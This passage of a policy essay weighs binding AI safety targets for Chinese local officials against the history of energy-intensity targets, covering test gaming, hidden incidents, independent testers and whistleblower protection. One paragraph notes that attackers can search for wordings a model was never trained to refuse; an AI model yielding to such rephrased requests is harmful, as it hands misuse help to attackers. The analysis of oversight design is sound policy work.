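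Energy intensity lasted as a target because a tonne of coal in 2025 was much like one in 2006. A test written for AI models in 2026 will be out of date well before 2030, and every revision gives the central government an opportunity to make the standard easier, as its revisions of the carbon figures did. Even so, the energy auditors kept their jobs when the measure changed, and people who know how to test one generation of AI models have a head start on the next.

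Supporters would add that a binding target gives safety formal standing alongside growth. Without one, a county leader who delays a popular AI project for a safety check gets no credit for it in evaluations. When sulphur dioxide emissions began to count in evaluations, officials accepted slower growth to reduce them. They might also accept slower growth to make AI safer.

Officials have usually treated binding targets as a pass mark and done just enough to meet them. A Chongqing leader whose models scored 91% on the content check would have no reason to aim for 99%, and could turn to attracting AI companies instead. Even a low pass mark would improve matters if local officials now do almost nothing about severe risks. But if companies already exceed it for commercial reasons, the target would mostly produce reports.

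Tuning models to a test is like cleaning up only the factories upstream of a monitor. It can do some good, just as the water near the monitors really did become cleaner. A company that trains its model to refuse a thousand test requests for help with a cyberattack will probably make it refuse many similar requests in use. However, misuse differs from river pollution because an attacker can search for a wording that the company never trained on, while a factory's neighbours don't go looking for the water that is still polluted.

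CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of a national standard published in 2025, questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. A binding target for local leaders could strengthen enforcement, but it could also lead them to press testers to approve models in time for their annual evaluation.

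Concealment is the more serious objection, and it matters more for AI than for energy. Burning a tonne of coal does the same damage whether or not it is reported, but when a hospital hides a dangerous fault in an AI system, every other hospital with the same system keeps using it. A ceiling on incidents would therefore discourage the reports that could prevent further accidents.

Supporters can fairly reply that people already hide AI failures. A company that reports a fault may lose customers, and officials who report a data leak may face punishment under existing cybersecurity rules. Without a target, local regulators also have little reason to look for failures. These problems are a reason to require more inspections rather than to cap the number of incidents officials may report. A cap would probably do more harm than good. An inspection target would bring some of the benefits supporters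 hope for and would give officials less reason to hide failures than a cap would.

Neither side has good evidence that a target would make leaders themselves think further ahead. A mayor who expects to leave in 2029 would still care mainly about results before then.

### How AI differs from energy

Dividing a national AI safety target among 31 provinces would make little sense for risks that arise when companies train and release China's most capable models. Every county burns coal or uses electricity from it, but only a small number of companies develop these models. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou, for example, and Moonshot and Zhipu are in Beijing, so a province like Qinghai can't do much about the risks.

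The central government could instead deal with the companies directly, as it did with large energy users in the Top-1000 programme. A few dozen developers would be far easier to supervise than 998 steelworks, power stations and chemical plants. Direct supervision would also bypass city leaders, who depend on these companies for tax revenue and prestige. But the central government wants the same companies to compete with American ones, so it would have its own reasons to be lenient.

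A local target makes more sense for risks from using AI, which are spread much more widely. A county can decide how its clinics use a diagnostic tool, whether a person checks the results, and what happens when the tool fails.

Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI incidents than for coal use, which happens in the province being evaluated. If a criminal in Guangdong uses a Hangzhou company's model to attack a water company in Gansu, officials in all three places could each argue that the incident belongs on someone else's record. Counting it where the damage happened would be simplest, but would punish the officials who had the least control over the model.

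The speed of change is another difficulty. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, told Senator Bernie Sanders in a conversation published by Tsinghua University that AI has a "pacing problem", because the technology changes much faster than governance. In April 2026, scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting in London warned that on current trends, groups with limited technical ability could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). If they are right, the danger will have changed before the current five-year plan reaches its mid-term evaluation.

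Planners fixing a number in March 2026 can't anticipate such changes, and amending the plan requires a vote of the legislature's standing committee. One solution is to put only the duty in the plan, such as testing every widely used model, and to update the test every year. But a binding target would then lose part of its value, because companies could no longer predict what the test would require in 2030.

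Economic growth always competed with energy saving, but AI safety competes with an adoption goal in the same policy. Chongqing's plan, for example, includes both safety targets and the 90% adoption goal copied from the State Council's AI Plus policy. In the framework that Li Zewei and colleagues propose, the spread of AI is one of the factors that increase risk. An official who does well on adoption may therefore increase the risk that a safety target is supposed to reduce.

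Suppose a county hospital wants to start using an AI system in December, but a proper safety check would take three months. Launching the system without waiting would add to this year's adoption figures. If the county already has the required number of inspectors, its leader gets no extra credit for waiting until they finish the check. A binding safety target would change her decision only if it required the check before launch.

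Safety can also help adoption, though. Hospitals might buy AI systems more readily if they could compare the systems' reliability, which is part of the reasoning behind the metrology guidelines. A serious accident could set adoption back for years, but the harm would be spread across the whole industry, and the local leader who hurried would bear only a small part of it.

### Design choices that could help

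The most obvious improvement is to take measurement away from those who gain from good results. A central testing body could pay its own staff, keep its questions secret and change them often, and test the models the public uses instead of versions that companies send in. It should also ban its contractors from selling other services to the companies they test, because cities managed to influence the firms that ran their air monitors. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) similarly calls for independent audits and research into verifying safety claims.

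The testers' independence would be limited in practice because much of the expertise is in the companies. Companies could help design a test's categories without seeing the questions, but some of their staff would move between the companies and the testers and take their knowledge with them. Central testers would also be independent of the companies and cities but not of the leadership, so they might find it hard to fail a Chinese model that the leadership badly wanted to succeed.

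People inside companies and hospitals often learn of problems long before an inspector does. Protected reporting would let them inform a central body without going through their employer or the city government, and would forbid retaliation. This would give the centre a source of information that local leaders don't control. But the protection is hard to enforce. If only four engineers knew about a fault, the company can guess who reported it and give another reason for not renewing their contract. Officials who want to avoid bad publicity may not welcome such reports either.

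Reducing the penalty for prompt disclosure would give companies and officials less reason to hide incidents. Suppose a county leader loses 10 points in her evaluation for an incident, and another 10 if she hides it and her superiors find out. As with false figures, she gains by hiding it if the chance of detection is low enough, in this case below 50%. If she lost only 4 points for an incident she reported within 24 hours, she would gain by hiding it only if the chance of detection was below 20%.

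If leaders were never punished for accidents they disclosed promptly, they would have no reason to hide them, but they could also be careless without penalty. A sensible compromise is to excuse the accident itself but still punish a leader who fails to fix a known fault or has a second accident with the same cause. Investigators would have to judge what the leader knew and when, which leaves room for favouritism. Officials must also believe that prompt disclosure will protect them, and those who remember colleagues losing their jobs after an accident may not.

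Chongqing's final plan includes a small part of this. It promises penalties in the city's credit system for hiding information about defects, and channels for public complaints. These measures make it riskier for companies to hide a fault, but the plan doesn't offer easier treatment to companies that report one.

Capacity targets avoid many of these problems because officials can score well without anything embarrassing happening. A plan could require every city to have a certain number of qualified AI inspectors, to inspect each high-risk system once a year, and to show in a surprise drill that it can shut one down within an hour. Inspections should earn credit for the faults they find as well as for their number, since otherwise an inspector could visit twenty hospitals without examining anything. But rewarding fault-finding too strongly would encourage inspectors to report trivial faults.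 Cities might also buy equipment for an emergency centre and leave it idle, as some did with computing power.

A veto could apply to deception rather than to accidents. Under the 2026 carbon assessment, falsified data can make a province fail automatically. An AI equivalent would fail a leader who hid a serious incident or interfered with a test, but would judge an accident itself by whether the required precautions were in place. This would work only with independent testing and protected reporting, because the centre would have to find out about the deception.

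Inspectors could examine a city's AI safety arrangements whenever its leadership changes, to make leaders care about what happens after they move on. They would record which systems had no recent inspection, which known faults remained and whether the response team could do its job, and add their findings to the departing leader's file. The new leader would have a strong reason to help the inspectors, because any problem they missed would become her responsibility. She might also exaggerate the problems to make her record look better later, so the inspectors would have to check her account as carefully as her predecessor's.
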